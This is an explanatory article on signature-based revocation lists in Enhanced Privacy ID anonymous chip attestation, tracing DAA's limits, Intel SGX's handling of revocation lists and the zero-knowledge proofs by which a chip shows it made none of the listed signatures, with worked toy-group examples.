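# Signature-based revocation lists in anonymous chip attestation, and the cost of proving non-revocation

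## Anonymous attestation and the problem of revoking a chip that nobody can name

Signature-based revocation excludes a compromised chip from an anonymous authentication scheme when nobody knows which chip it is or what secret key it holds, and the only evidence is a signature it made. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) presents the method as part of EPID, a scheme that the two Intel researchers designed for security chips in computers. A revocation manager copies part of the suspicious signature onto a public list. To be accepted as genuine, every chip must then also prove that it made none of the signatures on the list.

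This arrangement is odd because it puts the work on uncompromised chips. It makes sense only given the privacy problem that EPID inherited.

### Attestation without a name

Attestation is a signed statement by which a chip proves to an outside party, the verifier, that it is genuine and, often, what state it is in. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) gives the example of a computer that asks a service provider for a key to decrypt protected media. The provider wants to know whether the computer can keep that key safe, so the computer sends a measurement of its hardware and software. Because any program could invent such a measurement, a chip signs it with a private key stored in protected hardware. A program that imitates the chip does not have this private key.

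The simplest way to organise attestation is to give each chip its own key pair and a certificate from the manufacturer. This is secure as long as the chip's key stays secret, and it scales to any number of chips. But the chip shows the same certificate each time it attests, so a verifier can recognise it and record what it does, and verifiers who share their records can track it across services.

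Putting the same key into every chip would remove the identifier. But Camenisch points out in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* that if that key were extracted from one chip and published, verifiers could no longer tell real chips from fakes. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a security chip built into laptops and other devices), first tried an intermediary called a Privacy CA. This authority knew the permanent key of every valid chip and certified a fresh temporary key whenever a chip had to identify itself. It had to be online for every transaction, yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. It could also identify the chip by combining its records with a verifier's. Camenisch considered this trust problem the more serious one because it was unclear who would run such a service.

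Group signatures do not need the go-between. Chaum and van Heyst introduced them, and *Foundations of Group Signatures* describes a group with one public key, a different private key for each member, and a single manager who oversees the group. A signature that verifies under the public key shows that a member made it, but not which one. For chips, the group is all the chips whose signatures verify under the same public key. The issuer, usually the manufacturer, admits chips to the group. A good scheme also offers unlinkability, meaning that nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip. Hiding a chip's name is not enough to achieve this, because a chip that used one fixed pseudonym everywhere would still be easy to track.

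In the usual group signature scheme, a manager can "open" any signature to see who made it. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM. DAA gives the manager no such power. Instead, it uses a simple calculation to detect chips whose keys have leaked.

### The tag K = B^f

In mathematics, a group is a set with an operation, such as multiplication, that combines any two elements into another element of the set. For example, we can multiply any two numbers from 1 to 22 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, after which they repeat. These eleven numbers form a group of order 11, and because 11 is prime, the powers of any of them except 1 include all eleven. Exponentiation is repeated multiplication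 inside the group, so 4^7 is 8.

Each chip in DAA or EPID holds a secret exponent f. When it signs, it takes a group element B, called the base, computes K = B^f, and includes the pair (B, K), called the tag, in the signature. In the toy group, a chip with f = 7 produces the tag (4, 8) from the base 4 and (3, 2) from the base 3.

Computing K from B and f is quick. Recovering f from B and K requires finding a discrete logarithm, which is infeasible in a large group. Brickell and Li's 2007 scheme works modulo a 1,632-bit prime, in a group whose order has 208 bits. These sizes are meant to make finding the discrete logarithm about as hard as factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number.

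Privacy also requires that an observer who cannot find f be unable to tell that two tags share it. This requires the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption that, for random exponents a, b and c, no feasible computation can distinguish (g, g^a, g^b, g^(ab)) from (g, g^a, g^b, g^c). Boneh (1998), in *The decision Diffie-Hellman problem*, called the assumption "a gold mine" for building efficient systems with strong security.

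Anyone who could link tags with random bases could also break DDH. Suppose a verifier sees the tags (B₁, K₁) and (B₂, K₂), where B₂ = B₁^b. If one chip made both, then B₁, K₁, B₂ and K₂ are B₁, B₁^f, B₁^b and B₁^(bf), which is the first pattern. If two chips made them, K₂ contains an unrelated secret, so the four elements follow the second pattern.

### From a proof to a signature

A chip could write any value for K, so it has to prove that K contains its secret without revealing the secret. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

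*Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) describes the classic example of such a proof, which here would show that the chip knows the f in K = B^f. The group has order q.

1. The chip picks a random number v and sends V = B^v.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. The chip returns r = v − c·f, reduced modulo q.
4. The verifier accepts if V = B^r · K^c.

An honest chip always passes because B^(v − cf) · B^(cf) = B^v. In the toy group, with B = 4, K = 8, v = 5 and c = 3, the answer is r = 6 and both sides of the check equal 12.

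A prover who doesn't know the secret f cannot cheat reliably, because anyone able to answer two different challenges c and c′ after sending the same V could compute f = (r − r′)/(c′ − c). Without f, a prover can prepare for at most one challenge, and the chance of guessing a t-bit challenge is 2^(−t). By the same formula, a chip gives away its key if a faulty random number generator repeats v.

Anybody can produce a record that looks just like one from a real conversation by choosing r and c first and then computing V = B^r · K^c. A verifier who picks challenges honestly therefore learns nothing from the conversation except that the chip knows f.

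This version needs a live verifier to supply c. The Fiat–Shamir step replaces the verifier with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict. The chip computes c itself by hashing B, K, V and the message it is signing, so it still has to fix V before it can obtain c. Since a different message gives a different c, nobody can move the proof to another message, which makes the pair (r, c) a signature. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) builds up DAA from this step. The security argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, an idealisation known as the random oracle model.

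A full attestation proves both that the chip holds the issuer's certificate on some secret f and that K contains the same f. The chip uses one random number and one response for f in both parts of the proof, so the checks succeed together only if the exponents agree. The chip never reveals the certificate. The issuer does not know f, because the chip sends it in disguised form when it joins the group and the issuer certifies it in that form.

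### The dilemma in Direct Anonymous Attestation

DAA does not specify where the base B comes from, and the source of B determines both how private the chip is and how anyone can revoke it.

With a random base, the chip picks a new B for every signature, which makes its signatures unlinkable under the DDH assumption. If the chip's secret f becomes public, verifiers add it to a blacklist, compute B^f for each incoming signature and reject any whose K matches. But an attacker who extracts f and keeps it private can go on signing as a genuine chip indefinitely, because verifiers can't compute B^f without f.

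With a named base, B is a hash of the verifier's name, so the chip presents the same K to that verifier every time. A verifier who comes to distrust K can refuse it without learning f. The verifier can also count how often K appears and become suspicious when one chip seems to be in too many places. But it can also link all of an honest chip's visits. Camenisch, one of DAA's designers, judged DAA with such a base worse for privacy than the Privacy CA it replaced, and Brickell and Li report that privacy advocates disliked the option.

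The block also works only at the verifier that imposes it. A second verifier has a different name, which produces a different base and therefore a different K for the same chip. The unlinkability that protects honest chips prevents the first verifier from telling the second which chip to refuse.

A verifier can change its base name from time to time, and Camenisch describes the possible choices as a range from full identification to full anonymity. In their talk slides, *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, Brickell and Li suggest that a permanent name would be acceptable for registering with a bank, while a film service could change its name daily, so that two machines could not use one stolen key on the same day. However, a daily change also limits each block to one day, because the K that the service refused on Monday will not match the K that the same key produces on Tuesday.

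The issuer knows which chip it admitted but not the secret that the chip generated, so if it later learns that the chip was compromised, it has nothing to put on a DAA blacklist.

### What Brickell and Li added

EPID keeps the random base and lets the revocation manager exclude a chip using just one of its signatures. The manager publishes that signature's tag, and each chip then proves, in every new signature, that its own f is not the exponent hidden in the tag. Nobody has to know that exponent. Among several earlier revocation methods for group signatures, Bresson and Stern's already had members prove that their keys were not on a list, but it depended on opening signatures. According to Brickell and Li, none of the earlier methods could revoke the key behind a signature without the ability to open signatures.

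*Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) gives an example of why this matters. A server issues a different content protection key to each device that attests successfully. An attacker extracts the EPID private key from one device and, without publishing it, uses it to attest to the server and obtain a content key. He builds the content key into a "ripper", a program that copies protected media. When investigators find the ripper on the internet and extract the content key, they can trace it to the transaction in which the server issued it, and so to one EPID signature. They still don't know the private key or which device it came from. DAA with a random base would give them no way to revoke the private key, but EPID lets them revoke it using only the signature.

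The case depends on the server having issued a unique content key and kept the matching signature. Revocation also only prevents future use. Brickell and Li noted in 2009 that an attacker with one stolen private key and unlinkable signatures could collect many content keys before anyone noticed, and that finding one would not expose the rest. They therefore let the server request a named base at this step, so that each chip gets a single content key and its signatures elsewhere stay unlinkable. A thief who never uses a stolen key will probably never be caught, but an unused key does not harm the authentication scheme.

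### Why nobody can open a signature

An opening authority would have made revocation much easier. The revocation manager would open the suspicious signature, identify the chip and put it on a list. Brickell and Li considered this and rejected it, because an authority that can open one signature can open any signature at any time, and the person it traces might never find out. In EPID, a chip can compare its own secret with the list, and a user whose chip is not on it can be sure that nobody, including the issuer and the revocation manager, is tracing the chip.

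The user gets that assurance only through the chip. According to the slides, the owner of a revoked device would not know of the revocation unless the device reported it, and a policy built into the device sets the timing. Still, a chip that checks a public list provides a kind of safeguard that an opening authority cannot. The main differences between the alternatives compared in the slides are as follows.

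| Scheme | Can a verifier link two visits? | Can an authority trace any signature? | Can anyone revoke the maker of a given signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate per chip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group signature with opening | No | Yes | Yes |
| DAA, random base | No | No | No |
| DAA, named base | Yes, under the same name | No | Yes, under that name only |
| EPID, random base | No | No | Yes |

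The 2007 scheme has three revocation lists, and which one applies depends on what is known about the bad chip. The private-key revocation list holds leaked private keys that have been discovered, and verifiers check it by themselves. The signature revocation list holds tags from signatures made by unidentified chips, and each chip must prove that it produced none of those signatures. The issuer revocation list holds values that chips gave the issuer when they joined. It lets the issuer exclude a chip it knows by its joining record, and the other chips must also prove that they are not on it. Brickell and Li's 2010 version keeps only the private-key and signature lists.

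## From a suspicious signature to a list entry

A signature revocation list starts out empty, and its first entry comes from a verifier that accepted a signature and later came to doubt it. The signature itself doesn't reveal that the chip is compromised, since a thief with an extracted key can make signatures as valid and anonymous as anyone else's. The reason for doubt has to come from outside the signature, as it did when investigators found a content key inside a ripper. In Brickell and Li's 2007 scheme, the verifier sends the signature and physical evidence to the revocation manager, but the scheme doesn't specify what counts as evidence.

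Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, part of the 2016 documentation for its EPID software development kit (SDK), gives two possible reasons for revoking a signature. The signature may be linked to behaviour that suggests a compromised chip, or the chip may keep returning the same signature for the same message. An intact chip picks a new random base for each signature, so two signatures on the same message should differ, and identical ones suggest that something is replaying old output.

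Weaker suspicions do not justify a report. If a service provider has only received a complaint about a customer, Intel expects it to put the customer's signature on a private blacklist. Such a blacklist requires a named base and blocks the chip only under that name.

### What the revocation manager checks

A signature in the 2007 scheme has three parts. The first contains the tag (B, K) and a proof that the chip holds the issuer's certificate on the secret inside K. The second proves that the chip made none of the signatures on the signature revocation list, and the third proves that the chip is not on the issuer revocation list.

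After looking at the physical evidence, the manager verifies the first part. This requires the signature, the message and the nonce, a random number that the verifier sent to keep anyone from reusing an old signature. The chip computed the signature's hash from the message and the nonce, so a verifier that may want to report a signature later has to store both with it.

Without this check, a malicious verifier could submit any pair of numbers as a tag. A valid first part shows that the tag was made with a certified secret, but not that the chip did anything wrong, because an honest chip's signature also passes. Brickell and Li leave the physical evidence out of their security proof and assume that anyone who has obtained a chip's signature can revoke that chip. Keeping an honest chip off the list therefore depends on the manager's judgement of the evidence, which cryptography can't help with.

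If the manager is satisfied, it copies only (B, K) to the list, which is all a chip needs to test its own secret. This keeps the entry small, but readers of the list cannot repeat the manager's check. Brickell and Li suggest that a manager that is not fully trusted publish the whole signature behind each entry so that verifiers can check it themselves. Jeudy and Sanders (2026), in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, doubt that this would be acceptable if every chip had to verify every listed signature each time it signed.

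The manager then signs the updated list with its own long-term key and publishes it. It does this regularly so everyone can get the newest version and confirm where it came from.

### What the chip does with the list

The chip starts an attestation by sending the verifier a request. The verifier replies with a challenge containing the message, the nonce, the signature revocation list and the issuer revocation list. The verifier keeps the private-key revocation list.

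The chip first checks the manager's signature on the lists, which prevents a verifier from adding its own entries. It then computes B_i^f for each entry (B_i, K_i) in the signature revocation list and compares the result with K_i. If the two are equal, the chip made the listed signature and has been revoked, so it stops without signing.

Suppose the list contains (3, 2), the tag that the chip with f = 7 made from the base 3 in the toy group. When this chip receives the list, it computes 3^7 = 2, finds a match and stops. A chip with f = 5 gets 3^5 = 13 and continues. A chip will find a match whichever of its signatures the manager listed, because all of its tags use the same exponent.

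A thief who runs an extracted key in his own software can skip the comparison, but he still cannot get past the verifier, which requires a proof of non-revocation for every entry. Nobody can make that proof for an entry that matches their secret. The comparison only lets an intact chip detect its own revocation before it attempts the proof.

The chip may also fetch the lists directly from the manager, but Brickell and Li do not require this. They make the verifier responsible for having the latest version. If the verifier sends an old list, it may accept chips that the manager has revoked since issuing that list.

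### Why a signature cannot be checked against a later list

To prove that it has not been revoked, the chip hashes the whole list together with the message and the nonce. The verifier repeats the calculation with its own copy of the list. If the copies differ by even one entry, the hashes differ and verification fails. The verifier cannot ignore the mismatch, because the signature contains no proof about any entry added after the chip signed.

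A verifier therefore cannot check a signature it already has against a newer signature revocation list, but can check it against any version of the private-key revocation list, as Brickell and Li explain in their 2010 paper.

Suppose a server accepts a signature with the tag (B₁, K₁) on Monday, and on Tuesday the manager lists a different signature by the same chip, with the tag (B₂, K₂). The server has both tags, but under the DDH assumption it cannot tell that they share an exponent. If the manager recovers the secret f, the server only has to compute B₁^f and compare it with K₁. It can do the same for every signature it has stored.

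Listing a signature therefore excludes a chip only from its next attestation onwards. If a service attests a chip once and keeps the session open for a month, and the manager revokes the chip on the second day, the chip keeps its access for the rest of the month unless the service requests a new attestation against the new list.

Brickell and Li do not consider this a practical problem, because the verifier sends the latest list with each challenge. That is a fair answer for a service that decides on the spot whether to admit a chip. It is less satisfactory for anyone who keeps signatures as records, because finding out a year later which of them came from compromised chips requires those chips' private keys.

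### At least one accepted signature for every stolen key

The manager can list a signature only after it has been made, so a thief who extracts a key and keeps it secret can use it at least once before signature-based revocation can stop him.

Formal definitions of security have to allow for this. Cryptographers usually write such a definition as a game and call a scheme secure if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. In Brickell and Li's 2010 unforgeability game, the attacker may extract keys from chips and enrol chips of its own. It wins by producing a new valid signature after every key it knows has been revoked, either directly or through a signature made with it. Signatures the attacker made before then do not count.

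Jeudy and Sanders use a later version of the game, which Sanders and Traoré introduced in 2021 and which does count them:

1. The attacker corrupts as many chips as it likes, and a counter n records how many. If it extracts a key from an honest chip, the game puts that key on the private-key revocation list. If it enrols a chip of its own, only the attacker knows the key.
2. The attacker submits a signature made for the current signature revocation list.
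3. If the signature is valid and new, a second counter s goes up by one, and the game immediately adds the signature to the list.
4. The attacker wins as soon as s is greater than n. Otherwise, it may try again with the longer list.

Suppose an attacker has enrolled two chips, so n = 2. It signs with the first key, the verifier accepts, and the game lists the signature, which makes the first key useless. The second key also yields one accepted signature before the game excludes that key. At this point s = 2, and the attacker has not won, even though verifiers have accepted two signatures from corrupted chips. A third accepted signature would win the game. It would have to come from a key that the list should have excluded, or from no certified key at all.

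The definition has to allow these n signatures, because an attacker can always get them by using each key once. If it allowed none, no scheme that revokes chips by their signatures could meet it.

The concession is also the best case for the defender, since the game identifies every bad signature as soon as a verifier accepts it. In practice, somebody has to notice the misuse, trace it to a particular signature and convince the manager to list it, and verifiers have to start using the new list. Until then, the thief can sign as often as he likes. In a secure scheme, listing one signature is enough to exclude the key that made it, but how many signatures the thief makes before that depends on how well people detect misuse. If the misuse leaves no trace, as when a thief only reads data that the server sends to any genuine chip, nobody may ever have a reason to report a signature.

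### The list in Intel SGX

Billions of chips use EPID, according to Jeudy and Sanders. Intel documented the handling of the list in most detail for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves. Before a company sends secrets to an enclave, it needs to know that the enclave runs the right program on a genuine processor. Intel calls such a company a service provider.

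*OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) describes how EPID attestation worked in SGX. The quoting enclave, written by Intel, held the machine's EPID key. It signed a statement about the program, called a quote, and encrypted it with Intel's public key, so that only Intel's attestation service could verify it. The verifier's job was therefore split between the service provider, which sent the list to the machine, and Intel, which checked the result. Intel was also the issuer and generated the lists.

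One attestation went as follows:

1. The machine told the service provider which EPID group it belonged to. Intel put machines with the same processor type and security version into one group, and Chen and colleagues cite Intel documentation that puts the size of a group in the millions.
2. The provider asked Intel's attestation service for that group's signature revocation list.
3. The provider passed the list to the machine, which signed a quote with a proof of non-revocation for each entry.
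4. The provider forwarded the quote to Intel.
5. Intel checked the quote against its revocation lists and returned a signed report with one of several results.

Intel's specification for the service defines the results that matter for revocation:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OK | The signature is valid and the machine is up to date. |
| SIGNATURE_REVOKED | Intel has revoked the signing key through a signature. |
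| KEY_REVOKED | Intel has revoked the signing key directly. |
| GROUP_REVOKED | Intel has revoked the whole group. |
| SIGRL_VERSION_MISMATCH | The machine did not use the latest signature revocation list. |
| GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | The signature is valid, but the machine's security version is outdated. The provider decides whether to trust it. |

Intel allowed a provider to store a group's list and reuse it until a version mismatch came back. A mismatch could also occur if Intel published a new list after the provider had fetched the old one. In either case, the provider fetched the new list and asked the machine to sign again. The provider was not supposed to trust a machine that repeatedly failed to produce a quote for the latest list.

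This arrangement removed a weakness of the 2007 design, in which a verifier with an old list might accept a revoked chip. Intel compared each quote with the newest list, so an old copy at the provider required only a second attempt.

Nobody had to trust the provider to deliver the list correctly, because Intel could see whether a quote matched the right list. One customer had noticed that the software for producing a quote would run without any list, believed that Intel did not sign the list, and asked whether it could skip the download. Intel's 2022 support article *What Is the Purpose of Retrieving the Signature Revocation List (SigRL)* says that the provider must fetch the list and send it to the machine. If anyone tampered with the list on the way, the attestation would fail even if the machine was valid. It would also fail if a valid machine signed with an empty list although its group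 had revoked members. Someone who altered the list could therefore shut out valid machines, but could not get a revoked machine accepted.

In another support article, Intel explained that if the service reported success but returned nothing, the group had no signature revocation list. A developer could easily have mistaken the empty reply for an error.

### Keeping the list short

Each entry slows signing for every chip in the group, so the issuer has a reason to keep out unnecessary entries. Intel's SDK documentation gives two rules for doing so.

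Before the issuer lists a reported signature, it checks the signature against all the keys on the private-key revocation list. If one of those keys made the signature, the issuer does not add an entry, because verifiers already reject that key. If the issuer later obtains a key whose signatures are on the signature revocation list, it adds the key to the private-key revocation list and removes those signatures from the signature revocation list.

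Both rules use the same test as the chip. Suppose the list contains (4, 8), (3, 2) and (2, 18), and somebody finds the secret f = 7 on the internet. The issuer computes 4^7 = 8, 3^7 = 2 and 2^7 = 13. The first two results match, so the issuer deletes those entries, and the chips in the group have to prove non-revocation against one entry instead of three. Verifiers still reject the leaked key because they check the private-key revocation list before the signature revocation list. For each recovered key, the verifier computes one exponentiation per signature, and the chip does no extra work.

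A single chip can also take up more than one entry. If a thief uses a key with two services before anyone notices, each may report the signature it received. The issuer cannot tell that the two signatures came from the same key, so it lists both, although one would be enough. The duplicates stay on the list unless the key becomes known.

How much the rules help therefore depends on how often issuers recover keys. Brickell and Li give the examples of a key found on the internet or embedded in software. Jeudy and Sanders find it very unclear how anyone would fill a private-key revocation list in practice, because only the chip knows its key. A thief who wants to keep using a key has good reason to hide it, so the entries that stay on the list longest probably belong to the most careful thieves.

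If the list becomes too long anyway, the issuer can replace the group. In Brickell and Li's version, the issuer creates a new group with an empty list, and each chip receives a new key after proving that it belongs to the old group and has not been revoked. Intel's documentation also gives slow proofs of non-revocation as a possible reason to revoke a whole group and replace it. Replacing the group eliminates the keys behind the listed signatures, but a thief whose stolen key nobody has detected can pass the same test and obtain a key for the new group.

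Intel does not appear to have published how long any real list became. In 2010, Brickell and Li expected revocation to be rare. They saw no need to revoke a computer that its owner had sold or had stolen, because the chip inside was still genuine, and they assumed that extracting a key from well-protected hardware would take a physical attack. That assumption now looks optimistic for SGX. Chen and colleagues mention several attacks that software can mount by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor carries out instructions before determining whether they are needed. These attacks did not necessarily make the lists longer, because Intel could mark a whole group as out of date until its machines were updated, without revoking any of them.

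The public documents give only two small clues about how long the lists are. Intel's specification prints a sample list that decodes to 80 bytes, which is too short to contain even one tag, since B and K take up 64 bytes each. In the support article about empty replies, a customer had queried the service and received nothing, which suggests that at least one group in use had no revoked signatures. Neither clue rules out long lists in other groups. New evidence is unlikely because Intel has turned to a newer type of attestation with identifiable keys, which Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* describes as the way forward.

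## How a chip proves that it made none of the listed signatures

A chip can test its own secret against each entry (B_i, K_i) on the signature revocation list, but the verifier cannot rely on the signer to report the result honestly.

### Why the chip cannot simply reveal B_i^f

The obvious method is for the chip to send D = B_i^f for each entry, along with a zero-knowledge proof that D has the same exponent as K = B^f in its new tag. The verifier would then check that D differs from K_i. This would stop revoked chips, because the chip that made the listed signature gets D = K_i and the proof prevents it from sending any other value.

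However, sending D would make honest chips traceable. B_i stays the same for as long as the entry is on the list, and f never changes, so an honest chip would send the same D with every signature. Suppose the list contains (3, 12), which comes from a chip with the secret 4. In the toy group, a chip with f = 7 would send 3^7 = 2 each time it attested, and anyone who saw the 2 again would recognise the chip.

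The entry would in effect become a named base, but it would do more damage, because a named base belongs to one verifier while every verifier uses the same revocation list. Two signatures would be linkable if their revocation lists shared even one entry, so a single revocation would end unlinkability for the whole group.

The chip therefore has to show that B_i^f differs from K_i while keeping B_i^f to itself.

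### Comparing two tags on a disguised base

In Brickell and Li's 2007 protocol, the chip disguises the entry before using it. For each new signature it picks a random exponent x and computes three values:

- U = B_i^x
- V = K_i^x
- W = U^f

Let f_i be the secret behind the entry, so that K_i = B_i^(f_i). Raising both halves of the entry to the power x preserves this relation, so V = U^(f_i). V is therefore the value that the revoked chip would have produced from the base U, and W is the value that the signing chip produces from the same base. The two are equal exactly when the chips have the same secret, so the verifier rejects the signature if V = W.

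With the entry (3, 12), the values come out as follows.

| Secret of the signing chip | x | U | V | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 9 | V ≠ W, accepted |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 18 | V = W, rejected |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 | V ≠ W, accepted |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 | V = W, rejected |

The chip with the secret 4 made the listed signature, so no choice of x makes V and W differ. V is B_i^(x·f_i) and W is B_i^(x·f), which are equal when f = f_i.

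The honest chip sends 13, 18, 9 in one signature and 9, 6, 4 in another. No position holds the same value twice, so the repetition that gave the chip away in the obvious method is gone. (The 9 appears in both triples, once as W and once as U, but that is a coincidence in a group with only eleven elements.)

The verifier rejects even an honest chip's proof if x = 0, because U, V and W are then all 1. This happens once in eleven attempts in the toy group, but practically never in the 2007 scheme's far larger group.

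### Proving where U, V and W came from

Without a further check, a revoked chip could send any U, V and W with V ≠ W. The chip must therefore prove that exponents x and f exist for which four equations all hold: U = B_i^x, V = K_i^x, W = U^f and K = B^f. The last equation concerns the tag in the new signature.

The proof extends the Schnorr proof from one equation to four. Brickell and Li's version adds the secret in the response, whereas the earlier example subtracted it, but this does not affect security.

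1. The chip picks random numbers a and b. It sends R_U = B_i^a, R_V = K_i^a, R_W = U^b and R_K = B^b, along with U, V and W.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. The chip returns s_x = a + c·x and s_f = b + c·f, both reduced modulo q, the order of the group.
4. The verifier checks four equations, one for each claim, and then checks that V ≠ W.

Suppose that the chip with f = 7 has made the new tag (4, 8), and that x = 5, a = 3, b = 6 and c = 2. The chip sends R_U = 4, R_V = 3, R_W = 6 and R_K = 2, and its responses are s_x = 2 and s_f = 9. All four checks succeed.

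| Check | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| B_i^(s_x) = R_U · U^c | 3^2 = 9 | 4 · 13^2 = 9 |
| K_i^(s_x) = R_V · V^c | 12^2 = 6 | 3 · 18^2 = 6 |
| U^(s_f) = R_W · W^c | 13^9 = 3 | 6 · 9^2 = 3 |
| B^(s_f) = R_K · K^c | 4^9 = 13 | 2 · 8^2 = 13 |

The checks on U and V use the same s_x, and the checks on W and K use the same s_f. This catches a chip that uses inconsistent exponents. The revoked chip with f = 4 might disguise the two halves of the entry with different exponents, say 5 for U and 2 for V. It would then send 13, 6 and 18, which differ as required, but no single x fits both U and V. Or it might compute U and V correctly and send W = 9, as if its secret were 7. But its new tag on the base 4 is (4, 3), which has the exponent 4, so no single f fits both W and K. In either case the chip can pass only if it guesses the challenge in advance.

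A revoked chip also cannot borrow the proof from an unrevoked accomplice. The accomplice's proof is about the accomplice's tag K, and the verifier checks that the pair (B, K) is the same in every part of the signature. To pass this check, the revoked chip would have to use the accomplice's tag in the part that proves possession of the issuer's certificate, but it has no certificate for the secret in that tag.

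The verifier must also check that U, V and W belong to the group of order q. Brickell and Li include this test in the verification procedure without much comment, but the proof is unsafe without it. Suppose the revoked chip with x = 5, which should send V = W = 18, instead sends V = 5, which is −18 modulo 23. Then V ≠ W, and whenever c is even the minus sign disappears from V^c, so the four checks still succeed. In the non-interactive version, where the chip obtains c from a hash function, it could retry with new random numbers until c was even, which would take two attempts on average. The test prevents this because every element of the toy group gives 1 when raised to the power 11, and 5^11 is 22 modulo 23.

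### Why an accepted proof implies a different secret

The argument uses the same device as for the Schnorr proof. Imagine a prover that can answer two different challenges, c and c′, after sending the same first message. Call its answers s_x, s_f and s_x′, s_f′. Dividing each check for c by the corresponding check for c′ removes the R values, and what remains gives the exponents:

- x = (s_x − s_x′)/(c − c′)
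- f = (s_f − s_f′)/(c − c′)

In the example, the challenge c′ = 5 would have produced the answers 6 and 8. Modulo 11, the formulas then give x = (2 − 6)/(2 − 5) = 5 and f = (9 − 8)/(2 − 5) = 7.

These exponents satisfy all four equations, so W = B_i^(x·f) and V = K_i^x. The verifier has checked that V ≠ W, which rules out x = 0, since both values would then be 1. Because q is prime, any other x has an inverse modulo q. Raising V and W to that inverse removes x and gives K_i and B_i^f, which must also be different. The prover therefore knows an f that is in the new tag but not in the listed one.

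Only one exponent f below q satisfies B^f = K, so the f in this proof must be the secret that the issuer certified.

### What the verifier can learn from U, V and W

Brickell and Li state that their protocol is not zero-knowledge in general. They show that it still hides what it needs to, provided that the entry's secret was produced in a certain way.

The R values and the responses reveal nothing beyond U, V and W, so any leak must come from those three values. As with the Schnorr proof, anyone who has U, V and W can choose c, s_x and s_f first and then calculate R values that fit. The result has exactly the same distribution as a real conversation.

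U is a random base and W = U^f, so (U, W) has the form of a tag, and a chip that sends it has in effect published a second tag beside (B, K). Under the DDH assumption, the two tags are unlinkable, so nobody can distinguish W from a random group element. If the verifier could distinguish them, it could also link ordinary EPID signatures without a revocation list.

V needs more care, because it contains the secret behind the entry. Brickell and Li consider two cases.

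If the verifier knows f_i, then V tells it nothing, because it can compute U^(f_i) by itself.

If f_i is random and the verifier does not know it, then (B_i, K_i) and (U, V) look like two tags from the revoked chip, and DDH hides the connection between them too. The proof first replaces V with a random element, which the verifier cannot detect, then does the same with W, and finally restores the correct V. At the end, U and V are still the two halves of the entry raised to some power, but W is a random element unrelated to f. Anybody could make such a triple. In the toy group, one could raise 3 and 12 to the power 5 to get 13 and 18, then pick any element for W. A verifier that cannot distinguish such a triple from the chip's triple learns nothing about the chip's secret from the chip's triple.

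The protocol is not zero-knowledge because V and W preserve the ratio between the two secrets. If f were twice f_i, W would equal V^2, and a verifier that suspected this could confirm it from one signature. The honest chip in the table has a ratio of 7/4, which is 10 modulo 11, so W = V^10 in both of its signatures. In a large group, nobody can calculate the ratio from V and W, but anybody can test a guess. When f and f_i are independent random numbers, a guess succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2^208, so the weakness has no practical use. However, a zero-knowledge proof must be safe for every pair of secrets, including related ones.

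The two cases match the ways an entry can legitimately get onto the list. If an honest chip made the listed signature, the chip chose its secret at random when it joined the group. If an attacker made the signature, the attacker had to know the secret to produce a valid one. By verifying a reported signature before listing it, the revocation manager also protects the privacy of all the other chips, because the check keeps out pairs whose secret is neither random nor known to the person who submitted them.

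### From one entry to a whole list

In the 2007 scheme, the chip runs one combined protocol for the whole list, which Brickell and Li call Protocol 2, instead of a separate protocol for each entry. It still picks a new x_i and computes U_i, V_i and W_i for each entry, but it proves K = B^f only once, because the new tag is the same for every entry. It also uses one random number and one response for f for the whole list. By Brickell and Li's count, this takes about 20 per cent less work than separate runs.

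The Fiat–Shamir step then turns the interactive proof into part of a signature. The chip computes all the R values and hashes them with the tag, every U_i, V_i and W_i, the message, the verifier's nonce and the revocation list. The output is the challenge c. The proof contains c, the response for f and, for each entry on the list, U_i, V_i, W_i and one further response.

The chip leaves out the R values because the verifier can recover them. For instance, the first check rearranges to R_U = B_i^(s_x) · U^(−c), and every quantity on the right is either in the signature or on the list. The verifier recovers all the R values this way, repeats the hash and accepts only if it obtains the same c. It also confirms that V_i ≠ W_i for every entry on the list.

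Brickell and Li have the chip prove K = B^f three times in a full signature, once in the certificate proof and once for each of the two lists it answers. They note that an implementation could merge the three proofs and run slightly faster, but they kept them separate to make the protocol easier to read.

### Why the issuer's own list is cheaper to answer

Each entry on the 2007 scheme's issuer revocation list is a value K = B_I^f that a chip gave the issuer when it joined. The base B_I is derived from the issuer's name, so it is the same for every entry.

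If a chip simply revealed B_I^f, the issuer could find that number in its joining records and identify the chip.

Protocol 3 disguises the common base instead. The chip picks a single x and computes U = B_I^x and W = U^f once for the entire list. For each entry K_i, it computes only V_i = K_i^x. The verifier then compares every V_i with the same W.

Suppose B_I = 2 and the issuer has revoked two chips with secrets 4 and 9, so the list contains 16 and 6. A chip with f = 7 picks x = 3. It gets U = 8 and W = 12, and the disguised entries are 2 and 9. Neither equals 12, so the chip passes. The revoked chip with f = 9 would get W = 9, which matches the second disguised entry.

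Each additional entry takes about two exponentiations in Protocol 3, compared with six in Protocol 2. The issuer still cannot find the signer in its records, because linking (B_I, K) from the joining record to (U, W) from the signature would require breaking DDH.

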